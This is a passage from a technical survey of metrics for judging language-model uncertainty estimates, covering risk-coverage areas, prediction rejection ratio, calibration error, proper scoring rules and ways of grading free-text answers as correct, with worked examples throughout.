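(1/n) × (1/p + 1/(p+1) + … + 1/n)

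In the example, the wrong answers are in positions 3, 7, 9 and 10, and they contribute 0.143, 0.048, 0.021 and 0.010 to the AURC. The error in position 3 alone accounts for 64% of the total. An error in position 1 would have 29 times the weight of one in position 10.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the limit for large datasets. If an answer enters the kept set at coverage c, the sum in the brackets becomes the integral of 1/t from c to 1, so the weight is −ln c. The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the edge of the most confident 1%, and it grows without bound toward the top. The weights average 1, so AURC is the model's error rate with confident errors weighted more heavily. Zhou and colleagues also compare two ways to estimate the weights from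 a finite sample. Both approach the true value as the dataset grows, but on the ten answers one gives 0.222, as before, and the other gives 0.205.

The original method (A) and the previous section's second method (B) both have an AUROC of 0.79. From most to least confident, B's answers are four correct, one wrong, one correct, three wrong and one correct. B's most confident error is in fifth position, while A's is in third, so B has a lower AURC (0.187 against 0.222) and a higher PRR (0.74 against 0.62).

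This weighting makes AURC vulnerable to incorrect labels. Suppose the correctness function had mistakenly marked answer 1 as wrong. A's AURC would rise from 0.222 to 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.500 of random rejection, and its PRR would drop from 0.62 to −0.05. Its AUROC would fall too, but only to 0.60. Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One pair of classifier and confidence score had a better AURC than another pair with both higher accuracy and a better ranking. The cause was a few confident errors out of 446, on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

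### The generalized curve

Traub and colleagues propose the generalized risk, which divides the number of wrong answers kept by the number of all answers instead of the number kept. It is the probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted, whereas the ordinary risk is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong. Each error adds 1/n to every point from its own position onward, so its weight is 1 − c, which falls linearly from 1 for the most confident answer to 0 for the least confident.

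The area under the generalized curve, AUGRC, has a simple relation to AUROC and accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

For two answers drawn at random, the first term is half the probability that one is wrong, the other is correct, and the wrong one has the higher confidence. The second term is half the probability that both are wrong. On the ten answers, the terms are 0.05 and 0.08, so the AUGRC is 0.13 for both A and B. Random rejection would give 0.20, and a perfect ranking would give 0.08.

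Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. Rankings under both metrics were stable across 500 resampled versions of each test set, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the changes. The experiment can't establish which metric gives the right ranking.

When several methods score the same answers, each labeled correct or wrong, accuracy is constant, so by the formula AUGRC ranks the methods exactly as AUROC does. AUGRC adds information beyond AUROC only if the methods change the answers or the labels are graded. Like AUROC, it cannot distinguish A from B.

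AUGRC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so it can improve even when the ranking gets much worse. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared a standard version of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B with one trained to reason at length. On MathVista, a set of math questions about images, accuracy was 63.6% for the standard version and 80.3% for the reasoning version. The AUGRC of sequence probability improved from 0.143 to 0.104, but its PRR fell from 0.432 to 0.011, hardly better than random. The paper's explanation is that the reasoning text reaches a conclusion before the answer begins, which makes the answer's tokens probable whether or not the conclusion is correct. The PRR of agreement among ten sampled answers rose from 0.345 to 0.767. AUGRC improved for both methods, so reporting it alone would have hidden the fall in sequence probability's PRR.

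Malinin and Gales used a similar curve for an earlier version of PRR. In their version, a person replaces each rejected output with a correct one, and the metric tracks the error remaining in the whole set. Random rejection then gives a straight line down to zero instead of a flat one. When answers are labeled correct or wrong, the remaining error is the generalized risk, and the resulting PRR equals 2 × AUROC − 1. A and B both score 0.58 on this version, but they score 0.62 and 0.74 on the version that Vashurin and colleagues use, which averages over the kept answers. Two papers can therefore report PRR and cite the same origin for it, but use different metrics that give different comparisons of the same methods.

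### Where the curve is cut

Many papers compute PRR over only part of the curve, on the grounds that nobody would deploy a system that rejects nearly everything. They stop at different places:

- Agnimo and colleagues use the whole curve.
- Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, stop at 75% rejection.
- *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), which introduced CoCoA, stop at 50%.
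- Ye and colleagues report PRR at both 30% and 50%.
- *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% on one dataset and 30% on another, roughly the share of hallucinations in each.

A cut can reverse a comparison. The table gives the PRR of methods A and B when the average covers every number of rejected answers from zero up to the cut:

| Cut | Method A | Method B |
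|---|---|---|
| 30% rejected | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% rejected | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 75% rejected (seven answers) | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Whole curve | 0.62 | 0.74 |

A does better at the two early cuts because its two least confident answers are both wrong, while B rejects a correct answer first. B does better at the later cuts because its most confident answers are all correct.

Cutting the curve also limits the weight of confident errors. With a cut at 50%, every error in the more confident half stays in the kept set throughout, so each has the same weight, about 0.69. A single mislabeled answer at the top can no longer dominate the result. But the metric then ignores the order of answers within that half, which matters to someone who wants to publish only the safest 20%.

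The ranking of real methods can also change with the rejection rate. On the combined function-calling tasks of Ye and colleagues, a version of semantic entropy adapted to code had a higher PRR than sequence probability at 30% rejection (0.43 against 0.40), but a slightly lower one at 50% (0.45 against 0.46). These gaps are smaller than the typical standard error for a single model, which is about 0.05. The gap over the whole curve is larger, with normalized AURCs that correspond to PRRs of 0.48 for semantic entropy and 0.63 for sequence probability. One likely reason is that all ten samples often agree on a function call, even a wrong one, and semantic entropy can't rank these most confident calls against each other.

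No single cut suits every purpose, but a PRR reported without its cut is incomplete. Agnimo and colleagues and Goloburda and colleagues both used LM-Polygraph, yet their PRRs aren't on the same scale. Matching the cut to the share of errors, as the speech study did, makes some sense because up to that point a perfect ranking would remove an error with every rejection. But it also gives the study's two datasets different cuts, so their PRRs measure different things.

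### A single operating point

The operator of a deployed system may learn more from a single point on the curve than from any area metric. The usual choices are the risk at a fixed coverage, such as the error rate when the system answers 70% of questions, and the coverage at a fixed risk, such as the share of questions it can answer with at most 5% errors. Non-specialists can understand both. For example, Ye and colleagues report that rejecting the most uncertain 30% of function calls raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on one group of tasks. The AUROC there was 0.78, but the gain can't be calculated from that number alone.

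The best point on the curve depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose each rejected answer adds a penalty of 1 because a person has to handle it. If each published error adds 1.5, method A's lowest total on the ten answers is 5, from keeping eight answers with two errors and rejecting two, while method B's lowest is 5.5. If each error adds 3, B's lowest total is 6, from keeping four answers, all correct, while A's lowest is 7. The two methods tie when each error adds exactly 2.

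Traub and colleagues consider the risk at a fixed coverage suitable for describing a particular application, such as telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. They reject it as a basis for developing methods in general, because a method tuned to one threshold may perform poorly at others. Researchers also have to choose the coverage before seeing the curves, because choosing it afterward can make almost any method look good.

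The main drawback of a single point is statistical noise, because it uses less of the data. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 answers and a method keeps 500, of which 20 are wrong. The risk is 4%, but with so few errors, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3% to 5.7%. If the method keeps only the safest 100 answers and four are wrong, the risk is again 4%, but the margin is more than twice as wide. Halving the margin at any given coverage takes four times as many questions. Two methods that score the same answers will keep many of the same ones, so the difference between their risks is somewhat less noisy than either risk alone, but a gap of one percentage point would still be hard to detect on a test set of this size.

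The curve comes from sorting a complete set of answers, but a deployed system receives questions one at a time and needs a threshold set in advance. *CUSP* cautions that a good AUARC does not by itself demonstrate a working policy for abstaining. An operator can set the threshold on one set of questions and measure both coverage and risk on another. If the new questions are harder, a threshold meant to keep 70% of the answers may keep only half of them, or keep 70% with more errors than before.

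## Calibration error and proper scoring rules

Confidences are calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the answers with confidence p is correct. Calibration makes it easier to choose a confidence threshold in advance. An operator who publishes only answers with a calibrated confidence of at least 0.9 can expect, without a trial run, that no more than 10% of them will be wrong. Liang and colleagues group calibration metrics separately from ranking metrics and from scoring rules, which depend on both calibration and ranking.

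Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so evaluators sort them into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy against the mean confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. Five bins of equal width give these points for the ten answers:

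| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to .2 | 10 | .150 | 0 | .150 |
| .2 to .4 | 9 | .300 | 0 | .300 |
| .4 to .6 | 7, 8 | .500 | .500 | 0 |
| .6 to .8 | 4, 5, 6 | .717 | 1 | .283 |
| .8 to 1 | 1, 2, 3 | .907 | .667 | .240 |

Expected calibration error, ECE, averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the n answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

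The result is 0.202. Maximum calibration error, a stricter measure, uses only the largest gap, which is 0.300 here and comes from a single answer.

### How the bins change the result

With two bins instead of five, the ECE of the same confidences is 0.052. The upper bin then contains answers 1 to 7. Their confidences add up to 5.42 and five of them are correct, so the overconfidence on answers 3 and 7 nearly cancels the underconfidence on the rest. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, use ten bins, which would give an ECE of 0.338 on these answers. Nothing would cancel, because no bin would contain both correct and wrong answers. On a fixed set of answers, splitting a bin either raises ECE or leaves it unchanged.

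ECE also jumps when a confidence crosses the edge of a bin. If answer 3 had a confidence of 0.801, the five-bin ECE would be 0.197. At 0.799 it would be 0.063, because this wrong answer would move from the overconfident top bin to the bin below, where it would offset the underconfidence.

Although coarse bins make ECE too low, small samples make it too high. Even if each of the ten answers were correct with probability equal to its stated confidence, chance would leave gaps between confidence and accuracy in most bins. The expected five-bin ECE would then be 0.221, above the observed 0.202, so the ten answers provide no evidence of miscalibration.

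This bias shrinks slowly as the number of answers grows. Suppose a perfectly calibrated method spreads its confidences evenly between 0 and 1. With ten bins, its expected ECE is about 0.10 on 100 answers and 0.03 on 1,000. Half of these answers are correct, so a method that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 is also perfectly calibrated. Its expected ECE on 1,000 answers is only 0.013, because all of them fall into one bin. The informative method therefore looks more than twice as badly calibrated as the uninformative one. An evaluator can estimate this noise floor by repeatedly drawing random labels, using a method's own confidences as the probabilities of being correct, and computing the ECE for each draw.

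Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of answers, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is not computed from one or two answers in one bin and hundreds in another. ECE still depends on the number of bins. The same ten answers give an ECE of 0.184 in five bins and 0.032 in two. When a model states the same confidence for most answers, as Qwen3-32B did, no rule can divide those answers into bins by confidence.

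Smooth variants of ECE remove the jumps at bin edges. One simple version averages ECE over every possible position of the edges. With bins 0.2 wide, this gives 0.163 on the ten answers, and changing the confidence of answer 3 from 0.801 to 0.799 hardly affects it. Other versions use a kernel, which gives nearby confidences more weight than distant ones. All of them require a choice of width, which can change the result substantially. With bins 0.5 wide, the averaged ECE falls to 0.077. A difference in ECE between two methods is weak evidence that their calibration differs unless it persists under several reasonable widths and exceeds the noise floor.

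### The Brier score and log loss

If a model gets six of ten answers right, giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 results in an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5. Anyone who knows the model's accuracy can assign that confidence without looking at the answers, so a low ECE alone doesn't show that a method is useful.

The Brier score doesn't have this weakness. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the correctness label y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

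Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The method's ten confidences score 0.170, better than the constant's 0.240, as they should. Answer 3 alone accounts for 43% of the method's total penalty.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a method gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer is correct with probability q, the expected penalty for reporting confidence c is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at c = q. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome, |c − y|, is not proper. For q = 0.7, its expected value is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 but 0.30 at a confidence of 1, so it rewards exaggeration. ECE with very narrow bins has the same problem, because it approaches the average absolute difference as the bins shrink to one answer each.

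With answers grouped into bins and ā as the overall accuracy, the Brier score splits into three terms:

Brier ≈ Σ (n_b/n)(confidence_b − accuracy_b)² − Σ (n_b/n)(accuracy_b − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The calibration term is a squared version of ECE. The resolution term is large when the bins differ in accuracy, which means the confidences separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. The base-rate term depends only on the model's accuracy.

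| | Ten confidences | Constant 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration (lower is better) | 0.053 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.123 | 0 |
| Base rate | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.240 |

For the ten confidences, the terms combine to 0.169 instead of the Brier score of 0.170 because confidences differ slightly within each bin. The split is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. Like ECE, the split depends on the choice of bins, but the Brier score doesn't require bins.

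The base-rate term is the same for all methods that score the same answers, but it differs between models, and this difference can hide a loss of information. The improved model from the AUROC section, which also answers questions 9 and 10 correctly, has a Brier score of 0.161. This is better than the original model's 0.170, but a constant confidence of 0.8 would get 0.160 on the improved model's answers. The Brier skill score, 1 − Brier/(ā(1 − ā)), corrects for the base rate by measuring how much a method reduces the Brier score of a constant confidence ā, as a share of that score. It is 0.29 for the original model and just below 0 for the improved one.

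Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is another proper scoring rule. The penalty is −log c for a correct answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. The average log loss is 0.516 for the ten confidences and 0.673 for the constant. Log loss and the Brier score differ most on confident errors. If answer 3, which is wrong, had a confidence of 0.99 instead of 0.85, the Brier score would rise to 0.196, still better than the constant's, but the log loss would rise to 0.786, worse than the constant's.

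A wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log loss, and language models do state 100% confidence in wrong answers. Evaluators usually cap the confidence just below 1, but the choice of cap largely determines the result. A wrong answer stated with 100% confidence adds 4.6 to the total with a cap of 0.99 and 13.8 with a cap of 0.999999. The Brier score is easier to compare between papers because no answer can add more than 1.

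### Turning scores into confidences

ECE, the Brier score and log loss all require the probability that an answer is correct, so most uncertainty scores need converting first. Even a sequence probability, which lies between 0 and 1, is the probability that the model generates those exact words, and it can be tiny for a correct answer.

Vashurin and colleagues compared four conversions as part of their benchmark, fitting each on answers they had set aside. The first two use only the uncertainty scores:

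- Linear scaling, or min-max scaling, maps the lowest score in the fitting data to a confidence of 1 and the highest to 0, with a straight line between them.
- Quantile scaling sets the confidence to the share of fitting answers with a higher uncertainty score.

Linear and quantile scaling both produce numbers between 0 and 1, but these numbers don't behave like probabilities. If the sequence-probability uncertainty scores in the fitting data run from 0 to 10, linear scaling turns a score of 2.11 into a confidence of 0.79. A single outlier at 40 would raise this to 0.95, even though the answer is no more likely to be correct. Quantile scaling resists outliers, but its confidences always average about 0.5 on data like the fitting data. If the model is right 80% of the time, ECE must then be at least about 0.3, however good the uncertainty method is.

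No rule that uses only the scores can avoid this. The same set of scores could come from a model that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 20% of the time, and distinguishing them requires correctness labels. The other two conversions in the benchmark therefore use labels or a graded measure of quality. Binning splits the fitting data by uncertainty score and gives each new answer the average quality of its bin. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve on which confidence never rises as uncertainty rises.

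Isotonic regression can be done by hand on the ten answers. In order of increasing uncertainty, their labels are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, where 1 means correct and 0 means wrong. Wherever a value is higher than the one before it, the method merges the two into a block and gives the block the average of its labels, repeating until the values never increase. Answers 3 to 6 merge into a block with a value of 0.75, and answers 7 and 8 into a block with 0.5. The fitted confidences are 1 twice, 0.75 four times, 0.5 twice and 0 twice.

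The ECE of these confidences is 0 because each block's confidence equals the accuracy of the answers in it. Evaluators must therefore fit the conversion on one set of answers and test it on another. Ordinary isotonic regression also creates ties, here within four blocks of answers. Vashurin and colleagues used a variant called centered isotonic regression, which connects the centers of the blocks with sloping lines and so mostly preserves the original order.

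The benchmark measures calibration as the mean squared difference between confidence and an automatic quality score. With binary labels this would be the Brier score, so it rewards resolution as well as calibration. Binning and isotonic regression did clearly better than linear and quantile scaling for almost all the uncertainty methods. Isotonic regression also left the ranking of outputs nearly intact, changing the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) by at most 0.001 for all but one of the 23 methods compared.

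Binning changed the rankings a great deal, lowering the PRR of a method that counts the distinct meanings among sampled answers by 0.375 and raising that of P(True) by 0.784. Before binning, P(True) mostly ranked answers no better than chance, and often worse. Binning uses the labels to set each bin's confidence, so it can give high confidence to answers with high uncertainty scores and so reverse a misleading score. The improved score is a small trained classifier with P(True) as its input, and its PRR is weak evidence of how well P(True) ranks answers on its own.

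ECE has the same problem in a less visible form. Given enough labels, a flexible conversion can bring almost any score close to zero ECE. For a random score, it assigns every answer the model's average accuracy. The ECE that remains after a good conversion comes mostly from sampling noise and any mismatch between the fitting data and the test data, neither of which is a property of the uncertainty method. Comparisons with stated confidence can be especially unfair, because researchers often use the model's percentages without converting them. If entropy gets an isotonic conversion and the stated percentages don't, the difference in ECE partly reflects that only entropy was fitted to labels. Converting both in the same way and reporting a Brier score would be fairer.

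A single curve that converts uncertainty scores to confidence can be calibrated over a collection of tasks and badly wrong on each one, because it must give the same confidence to a translation and a summary with equal uncertainty scores. Vashurin and colleagues fitted each such curve on the combined fitting data from all their datasets. The answers of one model, Stable LM 2 12B, had an average quality score of 0.85 on French-to-English translation and 0.03 on summarization. Fitting one curve per task avoids the problem, but then every new task needs its own labeled answers.

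### Calibration without probabilities

Huang and colleagues proposed rank-calibration error, RCE, in *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024), to avoid the conversion. Their requirement is weaker than calibration: answers with higher uncertainty should be of lower quality on average. Let a(u) be the expected quality of answers with an uncertainty score of u. If the requirement holds, an answer that is among the 30% least uncertain is also among the 30% with the highest expected quality. RCE measures the average departure from this match:

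RCE = E | P(a(U′) ≥ a(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U) |

U and U′ are the scores of two answers drawn independently. The first probability is an answer's position when all answers are sorted by expected quality, and the second is its position when sorted by uncertainty. RCE uses only the order of the scores, so it can compare uncertainty expressed as an entropy with uncertainty expressed as a percentage. It also accepts graded quality without a cutoff. For these reasons, Agnimo and colleagues used it alongside AUROC and PRR, including on long answers, where their quality measure is continuous.

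Estimating a(u) requires bins again. Splitting the ten answers into five bins of two, from least to most uncertain, gives bin accuracies of 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The first bin contains the least uncertain 20% of answers, but 40% of answers are in bins at least as accurate, so its departure is 0.2. The departures of the other bins are 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, so the RCE, the mean of all five, is 0.16.

A perfect ranking, with all six correct answers first, would also have an RCE of 0.16, because its bins have accuracies of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the definition penalizes ties in expected quality between answers with different scores. A constant score has an RCE of 0, because both probabilities equal 1 for every answer, so RCE shares ECE's main weakness. It can also penalize a method for separating correct and wrong answers completely. RCE works best as a check on whether quality falls steadily as uncertainty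 rises, alongside a metric of how well the method separates good answers from bad ones.

The RCE estimate is also too low when scores are uninformative. If the scores vary but are unrelated to quality, a(u) is flat and the true RCE is 0.5. In a finite sample, however, the bins' estimated accuracies fall in a random order, and the estimated RCE is near 0.33 when there are many bins. Adding answers to each bin doesn't fix this, because the estimated accuracies almost never tie exactly.

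### The costs a metric takes for granted

Users generally want calibrated confidences because they have to make decisions, and mistakes differ in cost. Suppose withholding a correct answer costs c and publishing a wrong one costs 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1. The cheapest policy is to withhold an answer whenever its probability of being wrong is greater than c. On the ten answers, the total costs are:

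| c | Ten confidences | Constant 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

At c = 0.2, where publishing an error is four times as bad as withholding a correct answer, the constant does better. A user relying on the constant withholds every answer, whereas a user relying on the method publishes answer 3 and withholds four correct answers. At c = 0.5, the method does better. Which set of confidences is more useful depends on c, so a metric that ranks them without using c must implicitly weight some values of c more than others.

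Schneider and colleagues turn this observation into a test for metrics, which they call decision-alignment. They start with a family of decisions, such as the one above for every c, and look for a fixed set of weights over the family, which they call a prior. A metric M is decision-aligned if some prior π exists such that, for any fixed labels y and all predictions f,

h(M(f, y)) = ∫ −U_c(f, y) π(c) dc

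where U_c is the utility (minus the average cost) at c, and h is a strictly increasing function that may depend on the labels. Put simply, the metric must order any two sets of predictions exactly as their average utility under the prior would, including ties.

ECE fails this test for yes-or-no decisions. Under any prior over costs, the total cost is a sum over separate answers, so whether changing one confidence reduces it can't depend on the other confidences. But whether the change reduces ECE can depend on them. Suppose a bin contains four answers, three of them correct, each with a confidence of 0.75, which gives an ECE of 0. Raising the confidence of one correct answer to 0.79 increases ECE to 0.01. If the other three confidences were 0.70, the same change would reduce ECE from 0.0375 to 0.0275.

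Schneider and colleagues prove the same for the area under the retention curve, which has the same formula as AURC, and for error detection, which is AUROC with errors as the positive class. Both depend on how an answer ranks among the others. Halving all ten confidences leaves the AUROC at 0.79 and the AURC at 0.222, but it raises every answer's stated probability of being wrong above one half. At c = 0.5, the user would then withhold all of them, doubling the cost from 1.5 to 3.

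The Brier score and log loss pass the test for these decisions, and their priors π(c) follow from older results on proper scoring rules. The Brier score gives every c the same weight, π(c) = 2, so it equals twice the average loss per answer over all values of c. Log loss has π(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1, where one kind of mistake does almost no harm and a user hardly needs a confidence score. Accuracy puts all its weight on c = 0.5.

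Schneider and colleagues call all three priors pathological. That seems fair for log loss and accuracy but harsh for the Brier score. Equal weights are defensible for a benchmark whose designers don't know what its users will do, even if few users have costs near both extremes.

They instead choose the prior openly. A prior-weighted utility metric is the average loss under a stated prior for a stated family of decisions, and it is a proper scoring rule by construction. For yes-or-no decisions they use a Beta(2, 10) distribution, which peaks at c = 0.1. Its middle 90% covers cases where missing a problem is between about 1.7 and 29 times as bad as a false alarm. On the ten answers, where the problem to catch is a wrong answer, this metric is 0.090 for the method and 0.098 for the constant. The method's advantage is 8%, compared with 29% under the Brier score, because a cautious user gains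 less from these particular confidences.

Schneider and colleagues tested the metrics on ten classification models and ten regression models, with five datasets for each group. They ranked the models by each metric and by the utility of the resulting decisions, then used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the rankings agreed. They repeated this on 100 resampled test sets. Rankings by the proposed metrics agreed best with rankings by utility for the decisions those metrics were built for. For choosing a few top items and for abstaining from regression predictions, most of the usual metrics agreed little or not at all with utility. The comparison favors the new metrics, though, because each one averages over the same kind of decision used to test it.

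Their case studies are less circular. In one, a wind farm operator decides whether to bid in the next day's electricity market, with payoffs that depend on market prices:

| Metric | Median τ with payoff | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Area under the retention curve | −0.07 | −0.42 to 0.38 |
| Error detection | 0.07 | −0.38 to 0.56 |
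| First proposed metric | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Second proposed metric | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

The new metrics have the highest medians, but a τ of 0.16 means they order only about 58% of model pairs correctly, and both ranges include zero. The ECE in this study checks whether prediction intervals contain the stated share of outcomes, so it also differs from the ECE used for confidences. Schneider and colleagues report more reliable agreement in two other studies, on credit approval and peer-to-peer lending, even where the real costs were far from the prior they assumed.

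None of these experiments involved free-text answers or uncertainty methods for language models. They compared whole prediction models, which differ in their predictions as well as their confidence, while a benchmark like LM-Polygraph compares many scores for the same answers. The theorem still applies to any confidence that a user compares with a fixed cost threshold, so the method with the best ECE or AUROC isn't guaranteed to lead to the decisions with the lowest loss. The theorem doesn't show how often ranking methods by these metrics and ranking them by loss disagree in practice, since a metric fails the test even if it misorders a single pair of predictions.

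The theorem also assumes that users treat the confidences as probabilities. Entropy and graph scores must first be converted to probabilities, so their utility depends on both the method and the conversion. An operator with labeled answers can instead search for the threshold on the raw score that gives the lowest loss. Halving every score would halve that threshold and leave the loss unchanged. The order of the answers therefore matters more to this operator than their calibration, and a ranking metric may be a better guide than the theorem suggests.

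## Deciding whether a free-text answer is correct

Every metric in the previous sections needs a correctness label or a quality score for each answer. For multiple-choice questions, a program can compare the chosen letter with the answer key. Free text is harder to grade because an answer can differ from the reference in wording, length or meaning, and only a difference in meaning should make it wrong.

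Suppose the question is "On what date did the Titanic sink?" and the reference answer is "15 April 1912". Here are three possible replies:

- Short and correct: "15 April 1912"
- Long and correct: "The Titanic sank in the early hours of 15 April 1912 after it struck an iceberg."
- Fluent and wrong: "It sank on 12 April 1912."

### Matching words

Exact match ignores capitals and punctuation but otherwise requires the reply to be identical to the reference. It accepts the short reply and rejects the other two, although the long one is correct. Containment accepts any reply that includes the reference word for word. It judges all three replies correctly, but it would reject the correct reply "April 15, 1912" and accept the wrong reply "Not 15 April 1912 but a week later".

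Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, in any order. Precision P is the share of the reply's words that are in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that are in the reply, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R). The usual version, from the SQuAD reading-comprehension dataset, first drops "a", "an" and "the", which leaves 13 words in the long reply. The long reply has an F1 of 0.375, and the wrong reply has an F1 of 0.444.

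ROUGE-L, which comes from research on summarization, also takes order into account. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. If this series has L words, the reply n and the reference m, then P = L/n, R = L/m and

ROUGE-L = 2PR/(P + R) = 2L/(n + m)

The long reply has 16 words and contains all three words of the reference, so it scores 6/19. The wrong reply has six words and shares "April 1912" with the reference, so it scores 4/9. A benchmark then needs a cutoff to turn these scores into labels:

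| | Short, correct | Long, correct | Fluent, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 1 | 0.316 | 0.444 |
| Cutoff 0.3 | accept | accept | accept |
| Cutoff 0.4 | accept | reject | accept |
| Cutoff 0.5 | accept | reject | reject |

No cutoff classifies all three replies correctly, because the wrong reply scores higher than the long correct one. Published cutoffs differ. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses 0.3, and *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.5. *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision–Language Models* (Zhu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) tested 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

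A ROUGE-L cutoff also limits how long a correct reply can be. A reply of n words that contains the whole m-word reference scores 2m/(n + m), so with a one-word reference it can have at most five words at a cutoff of 0.3 and three at 0.5. This matters in practice because most reference answers in popular question-answering datasets have only one or two words, as Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress*, the reference is "1813", and the correct reply "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 0.15.

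Wang and colleagues defend ROUGE-L for short answers, comparing it to grading an exam by looking for keywords. Most of the models' answers in their printed examples are only a few words long. The defense is reasonable as long as answers stay short, but it doesn't cover synonyms. For a feature of topographic maps, for example, the answer "elevation" scores 0 against the reference "relief".

### Matching meanings

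Embedding similarity compares vectors instead of words. BERTScore gives each token a vector that depends on its context and matches it to the most similar token in the other text. Precision is the average similarity over the reply's tokens, recall is the average over the reference's tokens, and the score is their harmonic mean, F1. SentenceBERT makes one vector for each whole text and measures the angle between the two.

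Both can recognize synonyms but are weak on dates, names and numbers. "12 April 1912" and "15 April 1912" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors tend to be close. A strict SentenceBERT cutoff such as 0.9 may reject the long correct reply because it mentions the iceberg, while a looser one may accept the wrong date. Wang and colleagues prefer ROUGE-L partly because adding a few words to an answer can shift its embedding as if the meaning had changed.

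Other functions use models trained to compare texts. AlignScore estimates whether one text supports another, so swapping the texts can change the score. The long reply supports the statement that the ship sank on 15 April 1912, but the reference doesn't support the claim about an iceberg. BEM (BERT matching) is a small classifier that decides whether two answers to the same question are equivalent. Both models produce graded scores, so they need cutoffs too. Zhu and colleagues used 0.5 for BEM.

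A judge model receives the question, the reference, the reply and grading instructions. A capable judge should grade all three Titanic replies correctly. A judge that returns a verdict directly needs no numerical cutoff, but its instructions have to settle the same borderline cases. For example, the human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024) had instructions to reject "December" when the reference was "December 20", but to accept "December 20, in Paris" if the extra information was correct.

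Papers on uncertainty methods have used all of these approaches. Of 14 papers that Ielanskyi and colleagues list, five used ROUGE and five used a judge, sometimes alongside another function.

### Replacing ROUGE with a judge

*The Illusion of Progress* tested how much benchmark results depend on the method used to judge answers correct. The researchers collected answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. For each question, each model wrote one answer at a low sampling temperature, which the uncertainty methods had to score, and ten other samples that varied more. The researchers labeled every answer as correct or incorrect twice, once using ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

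They tested six published methods. Besides perplexity and semantic entropy, these were length-normalized entropy, which averages the per-token uncertainty over the samples, and three measures of how widely a model's internal vectors spread (Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet). They also tried three scores that use nothing but length. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the three datasets, when the prompt contained no example answers:

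| Method | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
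| Mean length of the samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |
| Spread of the samples' lengths | 0.711 | 0.675 | 0.556 | 0.530 |

On both models, answer length beats every published method with ROUGE labels, but semantic entropy comes first with judge labels. Santilli and colleagues had also linked ROUGE's dependence on length to misleading comparisons of methods.

The paper concludes that all methods perform much worse under the judge. This is true for Mistral, but with Llama three of the six published methods improved slightly. The largest drop it reports, 45.9%, is for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE to 0.584 with the judge. The paper divides by the lower figure to get that percentage, and the drop relative to the ROUGE result is 31%.

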